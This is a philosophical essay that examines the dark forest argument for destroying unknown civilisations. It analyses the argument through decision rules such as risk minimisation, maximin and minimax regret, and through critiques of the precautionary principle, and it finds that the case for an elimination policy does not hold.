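# "Why Take a Risk?": When Precaution Recommends Destroying Unknown Threats

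## The argument for destroying anything that might be a threat

The dark forest argument is that a civilisation which detects another should destroy it at once, without waiting to learn whether it is friendly. The other civilisation may be dangerous, and destroying it removes the danger, so why take a risk? The argument comes from science fiction and from the debate over the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other technological societies in a universe that seems old and large enough to hold many. The same question arises outside space, for any party that can destroy another and cannot find out what the other will do.

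A *strike* is an act meant to destroy another party completely. A party is an *unknown threat* if the decider does not know its intentions, its abilities or even whether it exists. The argument applies equally to every unknown threat, so if it is sound, it supports an *elimination policy*, a standing rule of striking anything that might become a threat.

Dark forest strikes are nearly always preventive in the strict sense, although writers often call them pre-emptive. A pre-emptive attack responds to an attack believed to be imminent, while a preventive attack is aimed at a danger that may arise later. The target of a dark forest strike may never have heard of the attacker.

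### Two novels

The idea of systematic killing among the stars is older than the argument for it. In a 1983 review of the Fermi paradox, the astronomer David Brin described machines that roam the galaxy destroying other life. In *Xenology*, he calls these "deadly probes" a "dreadful idea". *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes a deliberate elimination policy, in which a civilisation sends out probes to neutralise, one after another, civilisations that might be hostile.

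Pellegrino and Zebrowski's 1995 novel *The Killing Star* gives a reason to destroy a potential threat. In the spring of 2076, without any prior quarrel, a storm of bombs moving at close to the speed of light wipes out every inhabited surface in the solar system. An alien later explains to the last man and woman on Earth that humans became too dangerous to have as neighbours the moment they learned to travel at such speeds. Any ship that fast is also a bomb. A 2012 post on a gaming forum, *Why is the universe so full of stars but so silent?*, gives the energy of 1,000 kilograms moving at half the speed of light as 3.3 gigatons, or 66 times that of the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded.

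The novel's characters reason from three laws of alien behaviour. First, aliens will put their own survival before ours. Second, a species that dominates its planet will be intelligent, alert, aggressive, and ruthless when necessary. Third, aliens will assume that the first two laws also apply to us. The third law implies that even a species with no wish to attack must reckon that others fear it and may attack because of that fear.

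A reader's review, *'The Killing Star' by Charles Pellegrino and George Zebrowski*, argues that the chance that a given stranger attacks may be tiny, but extinction is so severe a loss, and civilisations may last so long, that the only rational course is to hide and to destroy whomever one finds. The appeal to long lifetimes has some force. A neighbour with a one in 100,000 chance of attacking in any given year has about a 63 per cent chance of attacking at some point in 100,000 years. But this calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, and neighbours who have left each other alone for a thousand years have presumably learned something about each other.

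Liu Cixin gave the argument its name and an almost mathematical form in his 2008 Chinese novel *The Dark Forest*. In the prologue (Liu, 2015), the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie gives a younger sociologist two axioms for a science of "cosmic sociology". The first is that "survival is the primary need of civilization". The second is that civilisations keep growing while the total matter in the universe stays the same. Ye says a picture of cosmic society also needs two concepts, the *chain of suspicion* and the *technological explosion*, but leaves without explaining either.

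The chain of suspicion starts because neither of us can tell whether the other is benign. Even if you are benign, you may strike me out of fear, and even if you are not afraid of me, you may fear that I am afraid of you, and so on. A friendly message does not end the suspicion. In *Dark Forest Theory*, an article that rebuilds Liu's argument with game theory and checks the steps by computer, this holds if benign and hostile civilisations can send identical signals, because hearing one then does not change the probability that the sender is hostile.

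A civilisation can't feel safe because a stranger is weak, either, since a technological explosion may let a backward society overtake an advanced one in less time than it takes to exchange messages. Two civilisations a hundred light years apart need two hundred years to exchange a question and an answer, and nobody on Earth had a radio two hundred years ago.

Liu compares the result to a forest full of armed hunters, each moving in silence. If a hunter meets other life, whether a demon or an infant, "there's only one thing he can do: open fire and eliminate them" (quoted by Andrews in *What if aliens exist—but they’re just hiding from us?*).

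### Fearing a destroyer and becoming one

Much of scientists' criticism of the dark forest is aimed at its claim that the sky is silent because every civilisation is hiding. The astrophysicist Moiya McTier tells Andrews that not even cultures on Earth all behave alike, and a single society that announced itself would break the silence. This is a good objection to that claim, but it doesn't affect the advice to destroy possible threats. A civilisation deciding whether to strike another need only believe that the other might be dangerous, not that all civilisations are hiding.

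Ian Crawford, a planetary scientist, describes to Andrews a nightmare in which one civilisation decided to destroy every planet where it found life or technology. One such civilisation would be enough to explain the silence and to justify fear, but it would not show that anybody else had a reason to do the same. The Noahpinion blog essay *the dark forest hypothesis is absurd* distinguishes the claim that you should be afraid of "Space Hitler" from the claim that it is rational for you to become Space Hitler. The argument for striking makes the second claim, so it has to persuade a civilisation that has no desire to kill and would much prefer to live in peace.

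The forum post combines a precautionary argument with an evolutionary one. Its imagined civilisation detects a radio signal and can either answer or launch a weapon. A weapon travelling at half the speed of light arrives in the time a message takes to go and come back, so one side could be dead before the two could establish that they were peaceful. This is the reasoning behind the post's question, "why take the risk?" The post then adds that civilisations that do not think this way are killed by those that do, until only killers are left. Even if that is right, it is a prediction about who survives, and it bears on the choice mainly by making it likelier that the next stranger is a killer. It does not settle how high that likelihood must be to justify a strike.

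### The premises

The novel's two axioms create pressure towards conflict, but they do not by themselves justify a strike. *Dark Forest Theory* gives cases in which both axioms are true and peace is still possible: the two sides can verify each other's intentions, a higher power punishes whoever breaks a treaty, defence is so much easier than attack that strikes fail, or the parties can deal with each other often enough that each has a reputation to lose. The argument for striking therefore needs more premises, and it is easier to examine with all of them written out.

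1. The stranger could destroy us, now or later.
2. We cannot verify that it is harmless.
3. A strike would make our destruction less likely.
4. Nothing that the strike costs can outweigh that.
5. So we should strike, and strike every stranger of which the same is true.

The argument leaves out scarcity, which in the novel gives the stranger a motive to attack because matter is finite. The astronomer Seth Shostak objects, in Andrews, that across such distances each society would have near-limitless worlds and stars to exploit and little reason to fight over them. If Shostak is right, hostility is less likely, but premises 1 and 2 require only that it be possible, so they can still hold without that motive.

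Premises 1 and 2 establish that the probability of an attack is above zero. If we knew the stranger was powerless or harmless, a strike would remove no danger and premise 3 would be false. Given premise 3, premise 4 implies that we should strike, however small the danger removed. The argument therefore applies very widely, which is also a reason to examine premise 4 closely.

Each step is open to a different kind of objection. Premise 1, that the stranger could destroy us, is a factual claim, and someone may reply that the chance is too remote to count. Premise 2 is about knowledge. We can have some evidence that the stranger is harmless without having proof, and the evidence may improve if we wait. Premise 3 is strategic. A strike can miss, provoke a survivor, or show others where the attacker lives. *Dark Forest Theory* confirms the obvious limiting case, in which a strike that never succeeds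 is worse than waiting if it has any downside. Objections to premise 4 are mostly ethical, since the greatest harm may be to those the strike kills. The word "every" in the conclusion raises a problem of consistency, because possible threats are easy to find.

Premise 4 is a further commitment that does not follow from Liu's axiom about survival. *Dark Forest Theory* states the axiom as a ranking of outcomes, in which a civilisation prefers any outcome in which it survives to any outcome in which it does not, whatever else differs between them. But the choice about the stranger is between chances of outcomes, and one can rank survival above everything and still refuse to give up a great deal to cut the risk of extinction by one part in a billion. The same article shows that a finite loss from extinction can represent the ranking, so long as the other gains and losses at stake have a limit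 and the loss from extinction is more than twice that limit. A finite loss multiplied by a small enough probability is small.

The argument is related to the precautionary principle, a milder family of rules in law and philosophy that call for measures against serious harm before anyone has shown that the harm is likely.

### What the decider does not know

"Unknown threat" covers ignorance of three different things, and they do not all push the same way.

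The chain of suspicion describes ignorance of *intentions*. The decider can see the stranger and perhaps measure its strength, but cannot tell what it wants. Communication could in principle help, so the argument depends on communication failing.

Ignorance of *abilities* concerns what the stranger can do now and what it may be able to do later. *Dark Forest Theory* combines this with ignorance of intentions in one formula. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the stranger is already hostile, and a 5 per cent chance that, if it is not, it will become a lethal threat before we can check. The chance that it is neither is 0.99 × 0.95, or 0.9405, so the total chance of a threat is just under 6 per cent. Most of that comes from what the stranger may become. The calculation relies on the article's acknowledged assumption that a civilisation which becomes able to destroy another also becomes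 willing to. Many parties could kill their neighbours but do not, so a reader who rejects the assumption would use a lower figure.

The article proves that unpredictable growth in a technological explosion does not mean that anything might happen. If a society's leaps in capability can be arbitrarily large, it has some chance of reaching any level of power within the time it takes to check. If the leaps have a ceiling, however erratic they are below it, a society that starts far enough behind cannot catch up in that time. The claim that an unknown society could become a threat is then sometimes false, and in those cases an elimination policy would have to spare it, at least for now.

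Finally, an agent may not know *who exists*. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) treats the dark forest choice as one that an agent makes about a neighbour it has located "without knowing who else is there". No search can end this ignorance for good, because parties the agent has failed to detect may still be present. Of sixteen earlier treatments that Dam examined, ten assume a known set of players. Leaving out unseen parties matters because they do not simply add to the reasons for striking. An agent cannot aim at an enemy it has not detected, and an undetected witness may respond to the strike. Not knowing who is watching can therefore make a strike look less attractive, whereas not knowing the stranger's mind makes it look more attractive.

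### One stranger, two acts

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain, has a standard way to describe such a problem. An *act* is something the decider can do. A *state* is a way the world may be, which the decider does not control and may not know. Each act in each state leads to an *outcome*, which the decider values. Each state has a *probability* from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The *expected value* of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. When all the outcomes are losses, it is simpler to use expected loss, where a smaller number is better.

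Suppose a single stranger is hostile with probability *p*, where "hostile" means that it will destroy us if we leave it alone, now or later, for whatever reason. We can either strike it or leave it alone. Our extinction is a loss of 100, a strike is a loss of 30, and peace is a loss of 0. We also assume that a strike always works and that nobody retaliates, two simplifications that favour striking.

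| | Stranger hostile (probability *p*) | Stranger peaceful (probability 1 − *p*) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Leave alone | 100 | 0 | 100 × *p* |

At *p* = 0.1, leaving the stranger alone has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10. This is the average loss over many such cases. In any one case, we lose either everything (100) or nothing (0).

The figure of 30 stands for everything the decider loses by striking: the energy and material used in the weapon, any trade or knowledge the stranger might have offered, and the value the decider places on those it destroys. The figure is assumed, not measured, and would be smaller if the decider cared nothing for the stranger and much larger if it valued a foreign civilisation as highly as its own. Only the ratio between the losses matters, so losses of 1,000 and 300 would lead to the same choices as 100 and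 30.

Real decision-makers have more than two options. Dam distinguishes collaborating with the stranger from neither collaborating nor destroying, and the table puts both under "leave alone". A civilisation can also hide, and *Dark Forest Theory* finds hiding much easier to justify than striking. If extinction would be a large enough loss, staying silent is the better choice as long as some strangers are hostile and broadcasting makes detection more likely. How two civilisations act on their fears of each other is a question for game theory, and Navarro and Pereau (2026) apply it to Liu's plots in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*.

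This small table shows where the disagreement over premise 4 lies. The survival axiom holds in it, because surviving after a strike, with a loss of 30, is better than extinction, with a loss of 100. Yet at *p* = 0.1 the expected loss from striking is three times that from leaving the stranger alone. A decider who strikes anyway is going by the probability of extinction, which is 0.1 if they leave the stranger alone and 0 if they strike.

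## Minimising risk as a rule for choosing

Someone who considers only the probability of extinction is practising *risk minimisation*, which means choosing the act that makes catastrophe least likely, regardless of its other effects. The philosophers Bartha and DesRoches formalised this rule as an interpretation of the precautionary principle, and Stefánsson (2024) restates it before criticising it in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*.

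Each outcome has two scores. The first is −1 if the outcome is a catastrophe and 0 if it is not. The second measures everything else that is good or bad about the outcome. The decider averages each score over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and the average of the first score is simply the probability of catastrophe with a minus sign. Writing *P* for that probability and *V* for the average of the second score, the rule ranks act B above act A if

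- *P*(B) < *P*(A), or
- *P*(B) = *P*(A) and *V*(B) > *V*(A).

Ordinary value does nothing except break ties.

### From the rule to the policy

Let *q* be the chance that we are destroyed even if we strike. The rule requires a strike whenever *q* is smaller than *p*. The loss from striking does not appear in that comparison, so the rule would require the same choice if that loss were 3,000 instead of 30. The size of the gap between *p* and *q* doesn't matter either. If *p* is one in a billion and a strike removes the danger completely, the rule still requires the strike, even though the expected loss from striking is 30, which is 300 million times the expected loss of 0.0000001 from leaving the stranger alone.

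This reasoning uses only one fact about the stranger, that striking it would make catastrophe less likely. The rule therefore requires striking every party for which this is true, which is the elimination policy.

The policy would spare few parties, if any. A neighbour that has kept the peace for ten thousand years might still attack. A planet with only microbes might, in a few billion years, produce a species with weapons, and if sterilising it now makes our destruction even slightly less likely, the rule requires us to sterilise it. After some centuries apart, the home world may know as little about the intentions of one of our own distant colonies as about a stranger's. Even descendants who never leave home will inherit our weapons and may use them against their elders.

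The rule does account for a strike's side effects on survival. If a strike used up the fuel needed to deflect an asteroid, it might raise the total chance of extinction, and the rule would then forbid it. A decider with limited means must therefore deal first with the dangers it can reduce most. But this only sets the order of the targets. Once the decider has dealt with the asteroid, it must move on to the neighbour and the microbes, however much comfort it gives up at home or life it destroys elsewhere.

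Stefánsson applies the rule to the Large Hadron Collider, which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, tested in 2008. Before the test, a few critics argued that the machine might create a black hole and end humanity. CERN and the courts rejected the argument, and Stefánsson thinks they were right, but nobody could justifiably be 100 per cent certain that the critics were wrong. If cancelling the experiment carried no such risk, a risk minimiser would have had to cancel it, however much there was to learn.

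The difficulty also arises with smaller harms. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a short drive to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, with a 0.00000001 chance of a fatal accident. If avoiding a death takes absolute priority over relieving headaches, the drive is wrong however many headaches it would cure. Smith first tries a *de minimis* threshold, a probability below which a risk does not count, but finds that the verdict can then depend on how finely one divides the possible outcomes. Smith settles on judging whether a risk is small enough to ignore by how abnormal the outcome would be rather than how probable it is.

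Bartha, DesRoches and Steel defend the rule on practical grounds. When nobody can estimate the probabilities and values well enough for a full calculation, they argue, a simple rule that puts avoiding catastrophe first may lead to better decisions. Stefánsson grants that this may often be true. But it gives little support to the elimination policy, which applies so widely because it acts on tiny probabilities, and that is where the simple rule differs most from what a full calculation would recommend.

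### What counts as the catastrophe

Stefánsson notes that the rule's defenders give "catastrophe" no fixed meaning. A public health agency using the rule would still have to decide how many deaths are too many. If a civilisation with a weapon follows the rule, the definition can change which target it should attack.

In the case where the stranger has *p* = 0.1 and a strike is sure to work, we can add an independent chance of 0.01 that some undetected party will destroy us. If we leave the stranger alone, the chance that either destroys us is 1 − 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.109. A third option is to end our own civilisation. The table gives the probability of catastrophe for each act under three descriptions.

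| Description of the catastrophe | Leave alone | Strike | End ourselves | Act the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We die out | 0.109 | 0.01 | 1 | Strike |
| Others destroy us | 0.109 | 0.01 | 0 | End ourselves |
| Any civilisation is destroyed | 0.109 | 1 | 1 | Leave alone |

The result in the second row is absurd, but it follows from the rule. Nobody can destroy a civilisation that has already destroyed itself, but a strike cannot guarantee this outcome while unseen parties may exist. In the third row, a successful strike is itself the catastrophe, so the rule forbids it unless catastrophe is certain anyway. If the catastrophe is that anyone suffers from now on, ordinary life makes it almost certain, so the rule favours a painless death for everybody.

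The word "we" in the first description is also ambiguous. If it includes the colonists, destroying the colonies may make extinction more likely, because colonies could survive the loss of the home world. If it means only the people at home, the colonists count as strangers, even though the two groups share a history.

Most people who find the dark forest argument persuasive surely have "we die out" in mind, and they can avoid the stranger results by saying so. They still need a reason for choosing that description. The natural reason is that survival makes possible a great deal that we value, such as the lives of our descendants. But a strike can also make us lose things we value for the same sort of reason, and it is hard to see why those losses should matter only when the options carry an equal risk of extinction.

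### Other cautious rules

Risk minimisation is easily confused with *maximin*, the rule of choosing the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Maximin uses no probabilities. In the original table, with no unseen parties, the worst outcome is a loss of 30 if we strike and a loss of 100 if we don't. Maximin therefore favours the strike whether *p* is 0.9 or one in a billion.

*Minimax regret*, which the lecture notes *Uncertainty* list as Savage's criterion, selects the act with the smallest possible maximum regret, where regret is how much more an act loses than the best act would have lost in the same state. If the stranger is hostile, leaving it alone loses 100 when we could have lost 30, a regret of 70. If it is peaceful, striking loses 30 when we could have lost nothing, a regret of 30. Striking has the smaller maximum regret, so it is also the better choice under this rule.

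These rules can give different recommendations when the loss from a strike, *c*, changes. Maximin recommends a strike as long as *c* is below 100. Minimax regret recommends one only while *c* is below 50, because above that the regret of striking a peaceful stranger, *c*, exceeds the regret of sparing a hostile one, 100 − *c*. Maximising expected value recommends a strike only if *p* is greater than *c*/100, which is 0.3 for the original value of *c*. Risk minimisation sets no limit on *c*, so it can require a strike that the decider regards as worse than extinction.

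Giving survival *lexical priority* means ranking outcomes by survival first and using everything else only to break ties. Liu's survival axiom ranks outcomes this way, but a decider must also choose between different chances of survival. One way to extend the ranking is to treat extinction as an infinite loss, and Smith explains the problem with this. A doctor has three drugs that would each either cure a patient or kill them, with chances of death of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. If death is an infinite loss, the expected loss is infinite for all three drugs, so the doctor may use any of them. Likewise, if even a tiny chance of extinction remains after a strike, striking and not striking are equally bad, and an infinite loss gives us no reason to strike. The two-score rule avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities directly, which makes it a form of risk minimisation.

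The two-score rule violates continuity, an assumption of standard decision theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) states it, continuity means that for any three prospects ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. For peace, a sure strike and extinction, that gamble is a 0.7 chance of peace and a 0.3 chance of extinction. For a risk minimiser, no such gamble exists, because any chance of extinction makes a gamble worse than the strike.

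In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed a milder form of risk minimisation for investors, the *safety-first* rule. The *Comment* (2009) on a paper about the rule describes its objective as economic survival, which the investor pursues by choosing the portfolio least likely to end in disaster. *Roy’s Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) explains that the investor must also stay within a budget and keep expected final wealth from falling below the level that counts as a disaster. If we treat a loss of 100 as that level, one strike, at a loss of 30, is acceptable and safety-first favours it. The rule excludes four strikes, a loss of 120, however much safer they would make us, whereas a bare risk minimiser would carry on to the fourth target and beyond.

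### When the strike can fail

So far we have assumed that the strike always works. We now assume that it fails with probability *f*, and that any stranger who survives it, hostile or peaceful, destroys us in return. A failed strike therefore brings a loss of 100, the same as any other extinction. The table compares the rules at *p* = 0.1, first with a strike that always works and then with one that fails 5 per cent of the time. Each cell gives the figure for striking, then the figure for leaving the stranger alone.

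| Rule | What it compares | Sure strike | Strike with *f* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk minimisation | Chance of extinction | 0 against 0.1: strike | 0.05 against 0.1: strike |
| Maximin | Worst loss | 30 against 100: strike | 100 against 100: tie |
| Minimax regret | Largest regret | 30 against 70: strike | 100 against 70: leave alone |
| Expected value | Average loss | 30 against 10: leave alone | 33.5 against 10: leave alone |

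Maximin no longer favours the strike, because either act can now end in extinction. A common tie-breaker compares the next-worst outcomes, which are a loss of 30 if we strike and no loss if we don't, so it favours peace. Minimax regret, which previously favoured the strike, now favours peace too, because the outcome we would most regret is a failed attack on a peaceful stranger, in which we lose everything when we could have lost nothing.

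Maximin ignores probabilities, so it treats a very reliable weapon the same as an unreliable one if both could fail. A defender of the elimination policy may reply that a good enough weapon never fails. Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, argues that precaution of this kind has to apply symmetrically, and that its results depend on what the decider counts as possible. Someone who counts a one in a billion chance of hostility must also count a one in a billion chance that the weapon fails, and by that standard no strike on a well-armed stranger is sure to succeed. A stricter standard may make the strike sure, but it also removes the remote threats from the list of targets. Maximin therefore supports the whole elimination policy only if we apply a loose standard to the stranger and a strict one to our own weapon.

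Minimising risk can require an attack even when the strike might fail. It does so whenever *f* is smaller than *p*, that is, whenever attacking is less likely than waiting to bring about our end. This condition is still hard to meet when the threat is very unlikely. If an armed stranger has a one-in-a-billion chance of being hostile, the weapon must fail less than once in a billion attempts.

Microbes cannot retaliate, so if a strike on them fails, we are in the same danger as before. The chance of catastrophe after a strike is therefore *f* × *p*, which is below *p* if the weapon has any chance of working. Minimising risk therefore means sparing many strangers who could kill us but are unlikely to want to, and destroying those who can't fight back, which is an odd result for an argument that began with fear of powerful strangers.

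### Rawls's conditions and Sunstein's defence

There are serious arguments for attending to the worst case. The best known comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in arguing for principles of justice. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insists that the rule for choosing under uncertainty and the principle of fair distribution that shares its name are "two very different things". Only the rule for choosing matters here, and Rawls never recommended it for general use. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein sets out Rawls's three conditions for it (Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*):

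1. We cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or can do so only very unreliably.
2. We care "very little, if anything" for what we might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The alternatives have outcomes that we could hardly accept.

Sunstein quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner that shows why the rule is attractive. One option will bring you either 100 dollars or a bullet. The other will bring you either 50 dollars or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely the bullet is, you would be foolish to risk it for another 50 dollars.

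Economists objected to Rawls that only someone with an infinite aversion to risk would choose this way. Sunstein thinks the objection fails when the chooser has no probabilities to go on, because it assumes that some are available. Milton Friedman and others held that we may treat people as if they assign a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein replies that we could also infer probabilities from the choices of two Labradors, but this wouldn't show that the dogs, or we, have good grounds for them.

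Of the conditions, a strike on an unknown civilisation comes closest to meeting the first, because nobody has a record of past encounters from which to estimate *p*. But we may be able to set limits on *p*, and these are sometimes enough. Sunstein recommends checking whether one option is better across the whole range of possible values. If all we know is that *p* lies between 0.001 and 0.2, the expected loss from leaving the stranger alone is between 0.1 and 20, so a strike, with an expected loss of 30, is worse throughout. We need maximin only if the range includes values both above and below 0.3. The outcome of a strike is also uncertain, because someone who knows nothing about the stranger's abilities can hardly know how it would respond.

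The second condition is much harder to meet. With a sure strike, the guaranteed minimum is a loss of 30, and we might gain peace above it. The chooser in Gardiner's example gives up 50 dollars, while we would give up everything counted in the loss of 30, including whatever value we place on the stranger's people. A civilisation that cared nothing for others and expected nothing from them might meet the condition. If the strike can fail, there is no guaranteed minimum above extinction, so the condition cannot apply.

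Extinction fits the third condition. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty* separates irreversible ruin of this kind from everyday hazards such as crossing a road, where we roughly know the worst that can happen. But Rawls's argument also requires that the cautious option have no intolerable outcome, while the others do. A strike that might bring a fatal reprisal does not meet this requirement. Many people would also find it intolerable to have exterminated a harmless civilisation, even if they survived.

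Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation, but attractive under four conditions, one of which is that the worst cases are very bad and "not improbable". The one-in-a-billion stranger doesn't meet that condition. The 2024 essay adds a case that closely resembles the elimination policy, in which a society faces perhaps a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability and can remove each of them at a high price. Maximin looks prudent for any single hazard, but a society that follows it for all of them may spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for dangers that are less than catastrophic but 90 per cent likely.

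One could keep the concern for bad outcomes without making it absolute. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two grounds for this concern, pessimism when we cannot assign sharp probabilities and extra weight on worse outcomes even when we can, and argues that the second is the better foundation. Either can support rules that give the worst case more attention without ignoring other outcomes. Under such a rule, the downsides of a strike count again, and how much they count depends on the weight given to the worst case. *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* extends proofs that some precise versions of the precautionary principle conflict with other standards of good choice, then looks for another way to express the precautionary impulse.

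Sunstein's remaining defence of maximin depends on judgement about particular cases. For prudent regulators, the rule makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule does not itself cause extremely large losses. Even a strike that is certain to succeed fails the last condition if the stranger's civilisation is worth much to us. Sunstein concludes that when the probability of real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, strong protective measures are reasonable, and "if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it". This is harder to accept when the unneeded precaution is destroying a peaceful civilisation than when it is building a sea wall.

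## Possible threats, thresholds and consistency

A risk minimiser must compare the chance of catastrophe under each act. Someone who asks "why take a risk?" may skip this comparison and infer that because the stranger might destroy us, we must destroy it first. The philosopher Neil Manson examined this kind of inference in 2002. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, report his finding that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts. The damage condition is the feared harm, the knowledge condition is how much we must know about whether the harm would follow, and the remedy is what we should do. In the dark forest argument, the harm is our destruction and the remedy is a strike. The knowledge condition is about as weak as it could be, since we need only know that the stranger might attack.

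Manson calls a version with these features the *catastrophe principle*: if something might, for all we know, lead to catastrophe, we should adopt the remedy. This condition is met whenever we lack proof that the thing won't lead to catastrophe, even if we have no evidence that it will.

### The remedy is a possible threat too

Manson's objection follows an old reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that you should believe in God however unlikely God's existence is, because you give up little by believing and may gain an enormous reward. Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, illustrates the reply with Thor. Perhaps Thor exists and admits to heaven only those who believe in Thor and no other god. Believing in God might then keep you out of heaven, so by Pascal's reasoning you should both believe in God and not believe in God. In Turner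 and Hartzell's version, God rewards people who follow the evidence and severely punishes those who believe out of fear.

The catastrophe principle has the same problem when applied to a strike. For all we know, survivors of the strike would destroy us in return, or the stranger would one day have warned us of a danger that we would otherwise miss. These outcomes are possible and catastrophic, so the principle forbids the same strike that it requires. In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle "bans what it simultaneously mandates".

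Risk minimisation avoids this contradiction because it compares the two acts. But a defender who switches to it can no longer rely on the mere possibility of an attack. They must show that we are less likely to die if we strike, which is premise 3 of the argument, and our ignorance of the stranger is not evidence for that.

Clarke gives two reasons why people often miss the contradiction. We usually apply the principle to one proposed act at a time, so we notice the problem only if we think to apply it to the remedy as well. We also tend to judge how large a danger is by how easily we can recall examples of it, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A reader of *The Killing Star* has a vivid picture of what a hostile neighbour can do, but probably not of a strike that goes wrong.

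Clarke discusses the philosopher Per Sandin's example of a hiker who declines to drink from a mountain stream because a dead reindeer might be lying upstream. The hiker seems to think only about the danger of drinking, so this everyday caution may seem to support the principle. Clarke suggests that the hiker may also be tracking the risks of not drinking without consciously thinking about them. This is plausible, since a hiker close to death from thirst would presumably drink. If so, the example shows someone who finds the added safety worth a small sacrifice, which does not support making an unlimited one.

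Some official statements of precaution count against a strike. A 1994 conference on the protection of the seas declared that if an activity's worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about its safety is sufficient to stop it. Firing a weapon is an activity in a way that leaving a neighbour alone is not, so, read literally, this rule forbids the strike but not peace. Some defenders of precaution have tried to avoid Manson's objection by giving our duty not to do harm more weight than our duty to prevent it. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, replies that this cannot justify environmental regulation, because a government that regulates is also acting and is responsible for the harm its regulations do. A civilisation that fires a weapon is likewise responsible for the harm it does, so if the distinction between doing harm and preventing it matters here, it favours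 leaving the neighbour alone.

Weaker versions of the precautionary principle avoid the contradiction but give little support to the elimination policy. The 1992 Rio Declaration holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious environmental damage. Someone defending the stranger could accept this, because it leaves open whether the benefits of a strike would justify the harm. Clarke, whose main concern is regulating new technologies such as nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, concludes that weak versions of the principle do not differ importantly from cost-benefit analysis, while strong versions lead to paradox when we apply them consistently.

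### Which possibilities are real?

A natural repair is to ignore far-fetched possibilities. Stephen Gardiner's 2006 version of the principle covers only realistic outcomes. In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, Read calls the rest "mad" threats, such as a Giant Pumpkin that takes revenge on the Earth for some unknown slight. Read accepts that no algorithm separates mad threats from credible ones, but denies that we need one. Following Wittgenstein, Read argues that a doubt needs grounds, and that being able to describe a disaster without contradiction gives us no grounds for fearing it.

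This seems a fair answer to Thor and the Pumpkin, since we can dismiss them without first writing down a rule for what to dismiss. It is less helpful with strangers, because this kind of judgement normally develops through experience, and nobody has experience of other civilisations. Sensible people could disagree about whether a planet of microbes is a credible threat to our descendants in three billion years.

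Even if everybody agreed on which threats are realistic, the principle could still contradict itself. Most reasons for thinking that an armed stranger could destroy us are also reasons for thinking that it could retaliate. If an attack is a realistic possibility, so is a reprisal, and the principle both requires the strike and forbids it. Steel points out that a minimum standard of evidence does not restore consistency when the harm from a precaution also meets that standard. Such a standard works better for the attacker if the stranger is weak now and we fear only what it may become, because a future attack may then be realistic while an immediate reprisal is not.

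We could demand more evidence, but this leads to what Turner and Hartzell call the threshold problem. If the standard is too high, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for. This problem is especially serious for a policy of eliminating unknown threats. Suppose we may strike only when we have some evidence that a particular stranger intends to attack. That stranger is then no longer wholly unknown, and we may not strike the many strangers about whom we have no such evidence, even though the argument was supposed to apply to them.

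Read also claims that the less we know about a serious threat, the more urgent it is to act, because we can't put a limit on how bad the worst case may be. Someone might use this claim to argue for striking a stranger. But Read's example is the climate, where the uncertainty is partly about the effects of our own emissions and the precaution is to emit less. With a stranger, the proposed precaution is a violent act with uncertain effects, so our ignorance gives us a reason to be wary of striking too. Read advises refusing a forced choice between two grave risks and looking for a safer alternative. Against a stranger, that might mean staying silent, building shelters or settling more than one planet.

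### Gardiner's conditions and Hansson's limits

Gardiner also proposes a core case in which maximin is clearly reasonable. The conditions resemble Rawls's. As Steel lists them, they are that

- we know nothing about the probabilities of the outcomes,
- the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe,
- the precaution costs very little, and
- every alternative to the precaution may end in catastrophe.

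A strike on an unknown civilisation meets these conditions no better than it met Rawls's, for much the same reasons. Steel thinks the core case is in any event too easy to be a guide, because several rules that normally conflict lead to the same answer there. It therefore cannot show which rule to follow when the precaution requires large sacrifices or is unreliable. Clarke agrees that Gardiner's version escapes the paradox, but finds that it covers far fewer cases than advocates of strong precaution want. The elimination policy is an extreme example of seeking wider coverage, since it applies to every possible threat, whatever sacrifices that requires.

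Hansson reaches four conclusions about maximin as a form of precaution. Two of them are that we have to apply precaution symmetrically and that the result depends on what we regard as possible. Both already raised problems for the elimination policy in the case of the unreliable weapon. Hansson adds that we have to exclude remote scenarios, but that there is no easy principled way to do so.

Hansson also concludes that maximin requires us to identify the worst outcome. Suppose we think that our extinction and our extermination of a peaceful people would both be terrible, but we cannot rank them. Then we cannot use maximin to decide whether to strike. The original table avoids this problem by assigning them losses of 100 and 30, but a decider who objects to those numbers may doubt that any such numbers exist. Hansson's remaining conclusion, that many cautious choices can add up to an incautious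 policy, matters most when there are many strangers.

### A precaution that does not condemn itself

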